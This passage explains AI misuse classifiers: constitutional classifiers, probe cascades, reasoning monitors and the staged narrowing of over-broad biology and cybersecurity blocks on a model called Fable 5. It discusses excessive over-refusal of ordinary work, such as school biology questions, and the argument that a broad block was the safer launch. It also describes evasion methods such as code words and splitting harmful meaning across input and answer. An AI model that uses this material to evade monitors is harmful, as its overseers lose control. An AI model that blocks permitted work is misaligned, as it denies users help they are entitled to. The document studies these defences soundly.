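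The allowed list can reduce leakage as well as over-refusal, as these invented scores show:

| Request | Score without the allowed list | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent production, plainly worded | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nerve agent production, disguised | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A pesticide chemist's question | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A student's question about balancing equations | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Without the allowed list, a developer who wants the pesticide chemist to get an answer must set the threshold above 0.80, which lets the disguised request through. With the list, a threshold of 0.50 lets her question through and catches both nerve agent requests.

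Sharma and colleagues tested this by training classifiers without the examples generated from the allowed list, while keeping the pool of ordinary harmless text. Including those examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. Leaving out any one of the three groups also made the classifiers worse, especially the classifier that checks answers.

Applying the published rules to people from the chemistry ladder shows where the two lists leave gaps:

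| Harmless user | Prohibited list | Allowed list |
|---|---|---|
| Student revising photosynthesis | Doesn't apply | Includes photosynthesis |
| Water-treatment engineer | Doesn't apply | Includes water purification |
| Historian of the First World War | Applies to details of production or delivery | Includes only very basic or vague information about chemical weapons |
| Pesticide chemist | Doesn't apply to ordinary pesticides | Doesn't mention pesticides |
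| Emergency doctor treating nerve agent poisoning | Doesn't apply to treatment | Doesn't mention treatment |
| Chemist checking compliance with the weapons ban | Applies to making reference samples | Has no exemption |

The allowed list is most detailed on subjects far from the target. Neither list settles whether the pesticide chemist's or the doctor's questions should be blocked, so the outcome depends on which training examples those questions most resemble. These rules were written for an experiment, and a developer could fill such gaps before deployment. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding topics that an earlier classifier had wrongly blocked and then retraining it.

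Supposedly harmless examples that very closely resemble prohibited content can also make the training data noisier, and the researchers left out one set for this reason. Questions from the doctor and the pesticide chemist are probably among the hardest to label consistently, so experts may need to write or check them.

### The first generation

The first prototype blocked about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because the researchers had put robustness first. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But attacks are much easier to resist when a system blocks nearly half of all traffic.

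The next version used the chemical weapons rules above, a longer list of allowed content and smaller classifiers. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

As with other safeguards, the average hides much higher rates near the target:

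| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than before |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| Users' chemistry conversations | 3.4% more than before |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA, a science test | 26.05% |

A classifier that blocks about one more conversation in 260 overall still blocks one in four advanced chemistry questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so much of the problem was detection error.

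The breadth of the rules probably mattered too. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the classifiers had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. The two systems also differed in their training data, so the broader target may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic first deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes their purpose as blocking a "narrow class of harmful information", which at first covered only biological weapons. The constitution had three categories: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be permissible but were relevant to the threats Anthropic was worried about. The safeguards were meant to stop a person with basic scientific training from getting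 the sustained help needed to make a weapon, not to stop someone from getting a single, commonly available fact.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that this narrower target gives weaker protection against attackers who need only a little guidance, and against routes to a weapon that it did not focus on. Anthropic considers both less likely than the threats it chose. It accepted some specification error to avoid blocking more harmless users.

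The report also warns that the deployed classifiers might be less robust than those people had attacked in tests, because they were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. Those tests included a public challenge using earlier chemical weapons classifiers. Of the 339 participants who bypassed the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average.

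### Judging the whole exchange

In the first generation, one classifier checked only the input and the other checked only the answer, a weakness that better rules couldn't fix. Attackers could spread the harmful meaning across the input and the answer so that each looked harmless by itself. For example, an answer written in agreed code words can look harmless to a classifier that doesn't have the question.

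In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They compared it with a rebuilt version of the first-generation system. Both systems used rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both had thresholds that produced a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

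The main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that paid attackers found. An attack counted as one if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt system and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier also had a lower refusal rate on real traffic, at 0.038% compared with 0.073%.

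Both error rates fell, probably because the classifier had more information. The pesticide chemist could benefit too, since an ambiguous answer about a toxic compound may look less suspicious when read with a question about crop protection. But the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the rebuilt system because a larger model checked every answer.

### How a cascade combines broad and narrow stages

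A cascade reduces the compute needed by using a lightweight classifier to select which exchanges a more compute-intensive one examines. The first stage can be broad because flagging a harmless request only adds some compute. In conditional steering, by contrast, a gate that opens by mistake usually causes a refusal directly.

Let $O_1$ be the share of harmless requests that the first stage flags, and $L_1$ the share of harmful requests that it misses. Let $O_2$ and $L_2$ be the second stage's error rates on the requests it receives. If the system blocks only what both stages flag, then

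$$\text{over-refusal} = O_1 O_2, \qquad \text{leakage} = L_1 + (1 - L_1)L_2$$

In this invented example, a model receives a million requests, of which ten are malicious. The first stage flags 5.5% of the harmless requests and 98% of the malicious ones. The second stage blocks 0.9% of the harmless requests it receives and 95% of the malicious ones.

| | Harmless requests | Malicious requests, on average |
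|---|---|---|
| Received | 999,990 | 10 |
| Sent to the second stage | 55,000 | 9.8 |
| Blocked | 495 | 9.3 |
| Overall error rate | 0.05% over-refusal | 7% leakage |

Over-refusal is very low because the two false-positive rates multiply, but leakage is higher than at either stage alone because the second stage can't catch a malicious request that it never receives. This gives the developer a reason to make the first stage very broad. If the first stage sent on twice as many harmless requests and missed only 1% of malicious ones, leakage would fall to about 6%. The second stage would have twice as much to check, but the additional harmless requests would probably be easy to clear.

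Each stage's error rate needs to be measured on the requests that stage receives. Harmless requests that the first stage flags are harder than average, so a second stage that wrongly blocks 0.1% of ordinary requests might block far more than 0.1% of these. The rates also vary by field. Suppose the first stage flags 80% of harmless questions about pesticides, and the second stage wrongly blocks 5% of those. The system would block 4% of all harmless pesticide questions, about 80 times the average.

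### A probe as the first stage

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models of different sizes. The smaller model sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one but used about 77% of the compute because it processed all the traffic.

They then replaced the smaller model with a linear probe, which reuses activations that the main model has already computed. At token $t$, the probe gives a raw score and a probability of harm:

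$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations from every layer, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers average the raw score over 16 tokens so that one alarming word can't trigger a flag by itself. Without this smoothing, a probe could easily make the same mistake as a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process.

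A second change deals with answers that become harmful only partway through. The training label applies to the whole exchange, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving a low score to an innocent opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

$$\omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With $\tau = 1$ and only two tokens, scores of 3 and −2 receive weights of about 99.3% and 0.7%. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening low with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a heavy penalty, which suits a system where one flag can cut off the rest of the answer.

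In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the probe was almost as robust as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, so on its own it would have refused more of them. As a first stage, it can send the requests it flags to the second classifier instead of refusing them.

The final system doesn't simply require both classifiers to agree. When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines the two raw scores:

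$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the final score is above zero. If a pesticide question scores 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier, the final score is −0.7 and the user gets an answer. If a disguised request scores 4 on the probe and −1 on the classifier, the final score is 1.75 and the system blocks it, even though the classifier alone would have let it through. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

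### What the new system achieved

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. About one in 110 escalated exchanges would therefore have ended in a refusal.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
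|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt first generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The largest improvement was in the refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the new rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That figure compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point increase measured a year earlier, under different rules, models and traffic. Compared with the rebuilt first-generation system, the drop was about 32%, and two of the other new systems refused less than the final one.

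Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all production queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the average over-refusal rate was probably somewhat below 0.05%. The rate could be much higher for chemists and biologists.

The evidence on leakage is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. None found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. But if the final system were as vulnerable per attempt as the rebuilt first generation, 198,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The attackers' questions and incentives had also changed. For the cascade of two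 language models, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### OpenAI's topic classifiers and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks for topics rather than signs of harm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers that check whether content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Content flagged by any of them goes to a second model, which reasons about where the answer fits in a detailed list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

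On the chemistry ladder, the first stage covers roughly the second rung, and the second stage, a reasoning model, makes the narrower distinctions. A student balancing equations and the pesticide chemist would probably both trigger the first stage. Whether they are refused then depends on how well the second stage can tell their questions from dangerous ones.

Screening for topic first can reduce leakage. A dangerous chemistry request that doesn't look suspicious is still about chemistry, so a topic classifier can send it to the second stage, while a first stage that looks for harm might miss it. But a topic classifier also sends on a lot of harmless material, which makes the system expensive to run if many users work in the field. A request that disguises its subject could still get past a topic classifier.

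For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations while it writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check to decide whether to block it or let it continue. A harmless user whose answer passes the check only has to wait longer. These activation classifiers have to be trained separately for each model.

A broader first stage cannot make up for what the second stage misses. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that OpenAI gave a figure of 84% for its monitor on one test set for an earlier product. If that is the share of dangerous content the monitor catches, it would miss 16% of similar content even with a perfect first stage. The model's own refusals could still stop some of what the monitor misses.

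SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on BioTIER, the biology benchmark by Marshall and colleagues. Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse (leakage), down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 4.7% of harmless requests (over-refusal), up from 1%.

These figures combine refusals by the model with blocks by the monitors, so they don't measure the cascade alone. Wrongful refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2% in OpenAI's biology tests of the model without the monitors. Changes to the model may therefore explain some of the increase in over-refusal that SecureBio found.

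### Fixed categories and policies read at run time

Other classifiers sort content into a fixed list of harm categories. Meta's Llama Guard, which Sharma and colleagues cite as an earlier classifier safeguard, is a well-known example. Developers whose needs match the list can use the classifier without writing rules or creating training data. But the categories limit how narrow a measure can be. If one category covers all weapons, switching it off to help an arms historian also removes the block on nerve agent synthesis. Llama Guard is somewhat more flexible than a strictly fixed classifier because developers can edit the category descriptions in its prompt.

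A policy-reading model goes further by taking the developer's own rules as part of its input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and the company describes the monitor for GPT-6 Astra as similar. A developer could add an exemption for pesticides and apply it to the next request without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares such models using F1, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of harmful content caught:

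$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Model | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| OpenAI's internal safety reasoner | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, large version | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, small version | 79.9% | 82.9% |

The small version did as well as the large one on these tests. But both tests cover general content moderation, which doesn't require telling a pesticide from a nerve agent. F1 would also be much lower on traffic where attacks are extremely rare, because precision would be low.

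Classifiers that work from written rules are flexible, but they can be less accurate and slower than trained classifiers. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, which can also be slow and expensive to run. Sharma and colleagues had similar results when they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions instead of training it as a classifier. Their trained classifiers were more robust, added fewer refusals and cost less than any of the three instructed versions. The models in that experiment are now old, so the difference could be smaller today.

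### What happens when a category is redrawn

Suppose a developer wants to exempt pesticides from a block on toxic chemistry, and later decides to block explosives as well. The work depends on the design:

| Design | Exempting pesticides | Adding explosives |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifier | Add pesticides to the allowed list, create examples, retrain and reset the threshold | Move explosives to the prohibited list, then do the same |
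| Probe followed by a classifier | Retrain the classifier and check the combined score; the probe may also need retraining | Retrain both stages |
| Topic classifier followed by a reasoning monitor | Change the monitor's policy; the topic classifier can stay the same | Extend the topic classifier if it misses explosives, then change the policy |
| Fixed taxonomy | Create new labels and retrain, unless pesticides already have their own category | Switch on an existing category, or create one and retrain |
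| Policy-reading model | Edit the policy | Edit the policy |

In a cascade, narrowing the target is usually easier than widening it. To narrow it, the developer can have the second stage allow more of the requests it receives, but adding a category to the second stage has no effect if the first stage doesn't pass on the relevant requests. A broad first stage therefore gives the developer more freedom to change the target later.

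Broadening what a constitutional classifier blocks means removing old rules as well as adding new ones. The published allowed list includes making a bomb, because the classifier was meant to block only chemical weapons. If a developer added explosives to the prohibited list without removing that entry, the training examples would contradict each other.

A developer can also use a policy-reading model while preparing a faster classifier to replace it. The policy-reading model could apply a new exemption immediately and label training examples for the replacement. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe trained on another classifier's scores performed about as well as one trained on labels from the synthetic data. But the replacement would also learn the policy-reading model's mistakes, so experts would still need to check examples near the new boundary.

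The developer has to measure over-refusal and leakage again after changing the rules, even when the change takes only a minute. For example, an exemption for pesticides could let through nerve agent requests that mention crops.

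## Claude Fable 5: a broad block narrowed in stages

A classifier is separate from the model it protects, so a developer can launch with a very broad target and narrow it later. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in 2026 and published some of the effects.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with almost all biology queries sent to a weaker model | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions |
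| July 1 | Return after a suspension, with an extra cybersecurity classifier | One reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases, more false alarms in coding |
| August 7 | New rules for the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |

### The launch

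Anthropic released one underlying model as Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted organisations, and as Fable 5, for everyone. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. The company said it no longer relied on them alone because it was more worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an exercise that illustrates the second reason. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented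 disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

Six teams are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the exercise helps explain why Anthropic wanted a broader target. The model had helped with expert research in general, and a list of weapons topics doesn't cover a skill that people can also use to protect crops.

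The narrow classifiers stayed in place alongside the new ones, so Fable 5 had a small target in biology that led to a block and a much larger one that led to a fallback. This gave most harmless users the milder response, but how mild it was depended on the product. In Anthropic's apps, the request went to Opus automatically and the user saw a notice. Developers using the API got a block and a reason for it, unless they had set up a fallback themselves. The restriction on AI development originally gave no notice, but by June 11 Anthropic had replaced it with a visible fallback.

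The figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all traffic, so it doesn't show how often biology users met a fallback. It also counts sessions rather than requests, and a session can contain many requests.

### An outside test on exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned and undated write-up, reports a small test of the launch safeguards. The test used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and ran them on Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Opus 4.8 received the same questions and answered all 120.

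| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5's safeguards |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |
| **Total** | **43 of 120** |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about which senses detect chemicals. The prompt told the model to reply with only a letter, so no answer could have given an attacker useful instructions. In the chemistry set, the safeguards blocked a question about how many phases can exist together in a mixture, which has little to do with weapons. In practice, the safeguards therefore seem to have targeted chemistry as a whole. By comparison, Anthropic's chemical weapons classifiers from 2025 had blocked only 1.5% of MMLU's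 chemistry questions.

The write-up emphasises that the safeguards blocked school biology more often than virology. With 15 questions per subject, that difference could be chance, since a gap at least this large would appear in about one test in ten if the safeguards blocked both subjects equally often. But they should have blocked school biology much less often than virology, and the test shows no sign that they did.

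The block rate of zero for computer security is also imprecise, since the true rate could be as high as about 22%, but it fits Anthropic's stated aim of not blocking textbook security knowledge. The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Half of them were in biology, chemistry or medicine, so ordinary users would have met far fewer blocks.

The test covers one configuration at one time, and the author warns that Anthropic could change the classifier without changing the model. The comparison with Opus 4.8 suggests that the test predates the August revision. The write-up lists its questions and scripts, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on the original safeguards.

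The author also never received a fallback answer. Instead, Claude Code returned an error stating that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. According to the write-up, one such error can stop the whole job when several AI agents work together. A student using the app would have received an answer from Opus, so the same false positive would have done much less harm.

### Scores that mix two models

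Fallback makes a model harder to evaluate because another model gives some of the answers. Suppose a biology test has 100 questions and the classifier flags 90 of them. Fable would get 80% right and Opus 70%, whichever questions they received.

| How the evaluator treats flagged questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Opus answers them | 71% |
| They count as wrong | 8% |
| The evaluator leaves them out | 80% |

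All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures what an app user gets, and the second measures what a developer without a fallback gets. The third measures Fable itself, but it is based on only ten questions. In a real test, those questions would probably be unusual because the classifier let them through.

Fallback also affects published results. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its overall index, four points ahead of the runner-up, Opus 4.8. The firm tested Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 could have supplied some of Fable 5's answers, and the real difference between the two models may be larger.

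Anthropic's comparisons did not all treat flagged tasks the same way. On a computer-use test, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. On most other tests, an Opus model completed the flagged tasks. On one coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two models share the same weights, so the safeguards probably account for much of the gap.

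Anthropic stopped reporting cybersecurity capability scores for the public version. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the classifiers fired consistently in every cyber capability test, which made the results nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, which outside researchers who have only Fable can't do. They have a similar problem in biomedicine, where an earlier evaluation of Fable 5 found refusal rates as high as 99.4% on one benchmark, a level at which the score mostly measures the classifier.

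### The suspension and the July classifier

The cybersecurity safeguards performed well in tests at launch. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Anthropic says the model complied with none. Outside testers in a reward programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

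Then the US government learned of the technique that Amazon researchers had used to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the new models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until July 1. The suspension was by far the broadest measure in this case because it blocked every request.

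For Fable 5's return, Anthropic added the classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more false alarms in coding. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it isn't an estimate of overall leakage. Anthropic distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which get requests in the safety margin answered, narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock many. It considered the Amazon technique minor because much weaker models could produce the same results. If that is right, the new classifier prevented very little real harm. Its main benefit may have been helping to end the suspension, which had affected far more harmless users than the extra false alarms would. When it announced the change, Anthropic didn't say how much false alarms had increased, so readers can't directly weigh them against the classifier's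 benefits.

### Four categories of cybersecurity work

After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list has four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, developing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't find | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
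| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, incident response, education | Allow, though the safety margin may catch some |

The chemistry ladder sorts requests by subject, but Anthropic's categories sort them by whether attackers or defenders gain more, so closely related tasks can end up at opposite ends of the scale. For example, taking malware apart to see how it works counts as benign but debugging it is prohibited, and a classifier that recognises only the subject can't separate the two.

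The categories also help to identify the cause of a wrongful block. A penetration tester hired to attack a company's systems does high-risk dual-use work, which the rules say to block, so only new rules or proof of who she is will help. If a programmer's ordinary debugging triggers the classifier, the cause is its threshold or a classification error.

At launch, CSO, a security news site, reported a case that looks like the second kind. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that Fable 5 had automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Incident response is in the benign category. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the classifier covered much more than the targets Anthropic later published.

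Part of the boundary depends on what other models can do. Finding a given vulnerability is high-risk if only Fable can find it and low-risk once other widely available models can. Anthropic illustrates this in a proposed scale for grading jailbreaks with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. Today it would get the lowest grade, because every scanner already detects the flaw. A target defined by uplift therefore needs regular revision even if the protected model stays the same.

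### What Fable 5.1 allowed in September

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing users to search for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often have only the compiled version. The classifiers also still block exploit development and penetration testing.

Anthropic's capability tests support the distinction between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Opus 5 was already available to the public, and users were allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities with it.

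| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that found a vulnerability in open-source software | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Top scores for exploiting those vulnerabilities | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Working exploits for the Firefox browser, out of 250 attempts | 245 | 221 | 131 |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were about equally good at finding vulnerabilities, so letting Fable 5.1 do this would give attackers little they couldn't already get from Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities, which Fable's safeguards still block. However, the test of finding vulnerabilities used software with known crashing inputs, so it may not show whether Mythos 5.1 is better at finding the rarest ones.

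Anthropic's announcement reports 60% fewer false positives in one passage, and in another says Claude Code users should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because an intervention can be correct and because the company changed the rules as well as the classifier. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, and 40 of those interventions were for vulnerability searches that the new rules permit. If the total fell to 40, interventions of the remaining kinds would have fallen only from 60 to 40, or by a third.

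The improvement is relative to Fable 5's previous safeguards, which probably included the July classifier and its extra false alarms. Some of the improvement may only have reversed the increase in false alarms from that classifier.

Fable 5.1's safeguards block harmless security work significantly less often than Fable 5's did, but more often than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Anthropic measured this on cybersecurity sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that a language model had identified as purely defensive. The company kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because it is more capable than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

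The September change came with some evidence about leakage. The new classifiers flagged all or nearly all of the harmful examples in a test covering the prohibited and high-risk categories. Anthropic and its outside testers also found no critical jailbreak. A test with scores this high can't detect small differences, but this is still reasonable evidence that the classifiers catch recognisable harmful requests. The tests of vulnerability searches used traffic selected by Anthropic's monitoring probes, so they could have missed requests disguised well enough to escape those probes.

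Anthropic has also tried restricting what users receive, instead of which subjects they can ask about. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that direct access to a model carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer it. Someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has less opportunity to do so. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, gives companies some of the benefit of Mythos without direct access to the model, so a defender can fix a vulnerability without being able to ask for an exploit.

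### The August revision in biology

Anthropic had already narrowed the biology safeguards on August 7. It had spent several weeks rewriting the rules, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier. The new exemptions cover questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Healthcare professionals can also get more help with clinical tasks.

Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback to another model, which by August was the newer Opus 5. On the chemistry ladder, the student balancing equations should now be more likely to get an answer from Fable. The pesticide chemist works in toxicology, so her questions would probably still go to Opus, as would questions about much of the research behind captopril, the blood pressure drug Anthropic uses to illustrate the benefits of studying toxins.

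Anthropic reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. This figure is combined, so the drop could have been larger in a chat app used for health questions than in a tool used by laboratories. When it launched Fable 5.1, the company instead described the same change as 85% fewer triggers for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

The two descriptions have different implications. If all biology fallbacks fell by 85%, the revised classifier allows most of what the original one redirected. Unless it also misses many dangerous requests, most of the original fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. If the 85% applies only to elementary questions, it doesn't show how fallbacks changed for professional research. The same reduction, applied evenly to the 15 high-school biology questions in the outside test, would leave about two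 blocked.

Anthropic gives no miss rate to measure leakage. It says only that it verified the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without a miss rate, readers can't tell whether fallbacks fell because the classifier got better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones or because a higher threshold made it less strict. Anthropic says the classifier got better, and the rewritten rules make this plausible.

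The earlier worked example shows how much the missing number matters. The broad block there stopped 27,000 harmless biology requests and missed 1% of ten malicious ones. Reducing the harmless blocks by 85% would let 22,950 of those requests through.

| Leakage after the revision | Extra malicious requests missed | Wrongful blocks avoided per extra miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | No extra misses |
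| 3% | 0.2 | About 115,000 |
| 20% | 1.9 | About 12,000 |

A developer who considers one missed request as bad as 29,700 wrongful blocks would favor the revision in the first two cases and reject it in the third. All three cases are consistent with 85% fewer fallbacks. The harm from a miss would also depend on the older, narrow classifiers, which might catch some of the most dangerous requests that the revised classifier lets through.

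### The dispute over blocked biology

Critics found the original block excessive. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz called the range of redirected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. According to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026), the over-blocking became a running joke, and some users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task. One observer joked that Fable 5 wouldn't explain how babies are made even after the August revision.

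Anthropic accepted in advance that the block would frustrate legitimate users. It argues that the alternative was to delay the model for "weeks or months" while it improved the classifier. The revision came 59 days after launch, which fits that estimate.

The broad launch was better for most people than a delay would have been. If Anthropic had waited until August, a biologist would have used Opus for all her work. With the fallback, she used Opus for biology and could use Fable for everything else. The argument is weaker for people whose sessions failed outright, but most of them could have gone back to Opus.

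The critics could reply that Anthropic had a third option, to launch on the same day with exemptions for obviously harmless subjects. The outside test supports this objection, since a question about giraffes and natural selection poses no danger. But every exemption also gives attackers something to imitate, and Anthropic says sophisticated attackers already disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Testing the exemptions against such attempts was part of the work that took several weeks. Outsiders don't know how earlier versions of the rules performed, so they can't tell whether a few simple exemptions would have been safe in June.

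A fallback also doesn't guarantee an answer, because Opus models have their own safeguards. Opus 4.7 refused most of the harmless protein-design prompts in tests by Weidener and colleagues. Anthropic's programme for verified life scientists includes more permissive versions of Opus as well as Mythos, which suggests that the standard Opus safeguards also hinder professional work.

Even when Opus does answer, how much a user loses in a fallback changes as the models improve. On a test of scientific research tasks in several fields, Anthropic measured scores of 29.0% for Opus 5 and 24.7% for Fable 5, a difference within the margin of error. Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6%. A scientist redirected to Opus 5 in August might have lost little on tasks like these, but in September she could lose much more from the same fallback.

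Drug researchers may lose the most, because molecular design is one of the areas where Fable still falls back to Opus. Nearly 50% of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 chosen targets worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical success rate of 10–15%. When Anthropic announced the next versions in November, in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it kept strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable and directed researchers who need more access to the expanded verification programmes.

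## Split tasks, disguised purposes and verified users

Refusal training, steering gates and classifiers all depend on the content of a request or an exchange. Some harmful projects consist entirely of requests with harmless content, and some requests are legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. Changing the list of blocked topics solves neither problem, so developers also monitor users across conversations and give wider access to people whose identity and work they have checked.

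### Harm assembled from harmless parts

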